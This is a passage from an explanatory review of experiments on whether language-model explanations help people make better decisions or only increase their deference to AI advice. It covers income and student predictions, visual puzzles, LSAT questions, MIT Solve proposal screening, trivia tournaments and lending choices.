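The early experiments mostly used highlighted words, charts or short arguments written by people. Language models can now write a fluent explanation for any recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. The recommendations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and were correct about 72% to 76% of the time for incomes and 67% to 69% for students. The experiment had no group working without AI.

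One group saw only the AI's predictions. The other three also saw explanations, which were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on the group. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.44), but people with neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people with predictions alone (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones.

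If people had followed both correct and incorrect AI advice five percentage points more often, their accuracy would still have risen by two points, because the AI was right 70% of the time. But with 80 people in each group and 20 decisions per person, the experiment would usually have missed a difference of less than about 4.5 points. The result is therefore consistent with an increase in deference too small for the experiment to detect.

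The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, and participants took longer to respond to them. The researchers thought participants might have found them unconvincing.

Explanations do not always increase deference either. In the staged experiment, the first of three in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and with an explanation added, it was 48.8%. The explanations were either heatmaps or text written by a language model.

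The researchers told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate, a rough average of two models' scores elsewhere. That figure overstates the AI's accuracy here. The detailed analysis covers 206 decisions in which the participant had first disagreed with the AI, and the AI was right in about 108 (52%). So its lead over the participants was probably closer to 15 points than to the 39 points that the 76% figure implies.

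The AI was still more accurate than the participants, and explanations still did not improve their decisions. Participants' accuracy went from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it when the AI was right, and stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong. Under the deference account, a more accurate AI raises people's scores if they follow it more. These explanations did not make people follow it more, so there was no reason to expect a gain. However, the experiment had only 27 participants and could have missed a modest gain.

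In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 tried ten harder puzzles. The unaided group was right 24.6% of the time, and the AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. The four groups with AI advice scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Their scores did not differ significantly whether they saw the advice alone or with written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities for each answer.

The accuracy gap here was 35 points, similar to the gap in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. But someone deferring at random would have to take the AI's answer in about 82% of cases to reach even the lowest of these scores. The bare recommendation had already brought people close to the AI's accuracy, so a persuasive explanation could add little. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the equivalent rate for the bare label was only about 30%. How much explanations can improve accuracy through deference therefore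 depends on both the accuracy gap and how much people already follow the AI.

The third experiment had a very different result. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions from the Law School Admission Test with advice from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly.

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
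|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with its answers alone, to 72.5%, while the AI alone scored 60%. Deference can't explain this, because deferring to a more accurate AI can't make students more accurate than the AI. Students also corrected more of the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations, whereas deference would have led them to correct fewer.

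This is the clearest recent evidence that explanations can do more than persuade. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did significantly better than those who saw human-written ones, which came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and had not significantly improved accuracy there. The quality of the explanation may therefore matter a great deal. ChatGPT-5 may have set out its reasoning in a way that students could check, which would fit the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify, but the experiment did not measure this.

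With 20 students per group, chance differences between students would rarely produce a gap of 24 points. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because the AI made only four mistakes and its explanations for those may have been unusually easy to recognize as wrong. The experiment also had no unaided group, so we can't be certain that students given explanations did better than both the AI alone and students working alone. They probably did, since students shown only the AI's answer scored 48.5%.

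### Expert users

Experts might benefit from explanations where crowdworkers and students do not, if relevant experience helps people find flaws in them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a real decision at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose and had to screen proposals for improving access to health care. In the study, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers judged which of 48 proposals should go on to the next round.

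Some screeners worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, with or without a written rationale. Screeners with AI advice were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those working alone. On criteria that called for personal judgment, screeners followed recommendations 12 points more often when they came with a rationale. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

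Unlike test questions, proposals have no correct answer, so researchers must judge the screeners' decisions against another standard, such as the opinion of an expert panel. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people alone, but that rationales made people follow the advice more often without further improving their decisions. Rationales may also have led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

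In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a news report on a more recent version of the study, Wright (2026) writes that the researchers now find recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Screeners who saw explanations were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

The versions differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice, but they consistently report that, compared with bare recommendations, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions. If the AI was more accurate than the screeners, following it more often at random should have improved their decisions. Their decisions did not improve, which suggests that the extra compliance was concentrated on bad advice. Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse movements and found that screeners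 who clicked more on the AI's reasons for a factual failure overruled the AI more often. These screeners may have been checking the reasons or looking for support for a decision they had already made.

Experts did far better with AI in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). In the study's trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players competed in teams with help from AI systems built on several language models. On part of the quiz, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

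| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human team before seeing the AIs | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Human team after seeing the AIs | 81.7% |

The AIs were about 17 points more accurate than the human teams, yet the teams and AIs together beat the typical AI by 22 points. This result is an exception to the average pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, and it shows that people and AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the AI is stronger. The question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AI had different strengths, and the players could compare two AIs.

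At least one person or AI initially had the right answer on 81.2% of questions. The teams' final score was slightly higher, so they must sometimes have worked out an answer that no person or AI had given. That would pass even Ferrario's stricter test, but the margin is so small that differences in how the researchers graded human and AI answers could explain it.

The explanations' contribution is less clear because every team saw the explanations. An experienced player who coded recordings of the games found that teams revising an answer relied on agreement between AIs in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and the explanations in 4.4%. However, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

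Explanations may be most useful to people who know something the AI does not. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. In the main experiment, participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants more often overrode its most profitable recommendation. When their own bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations.
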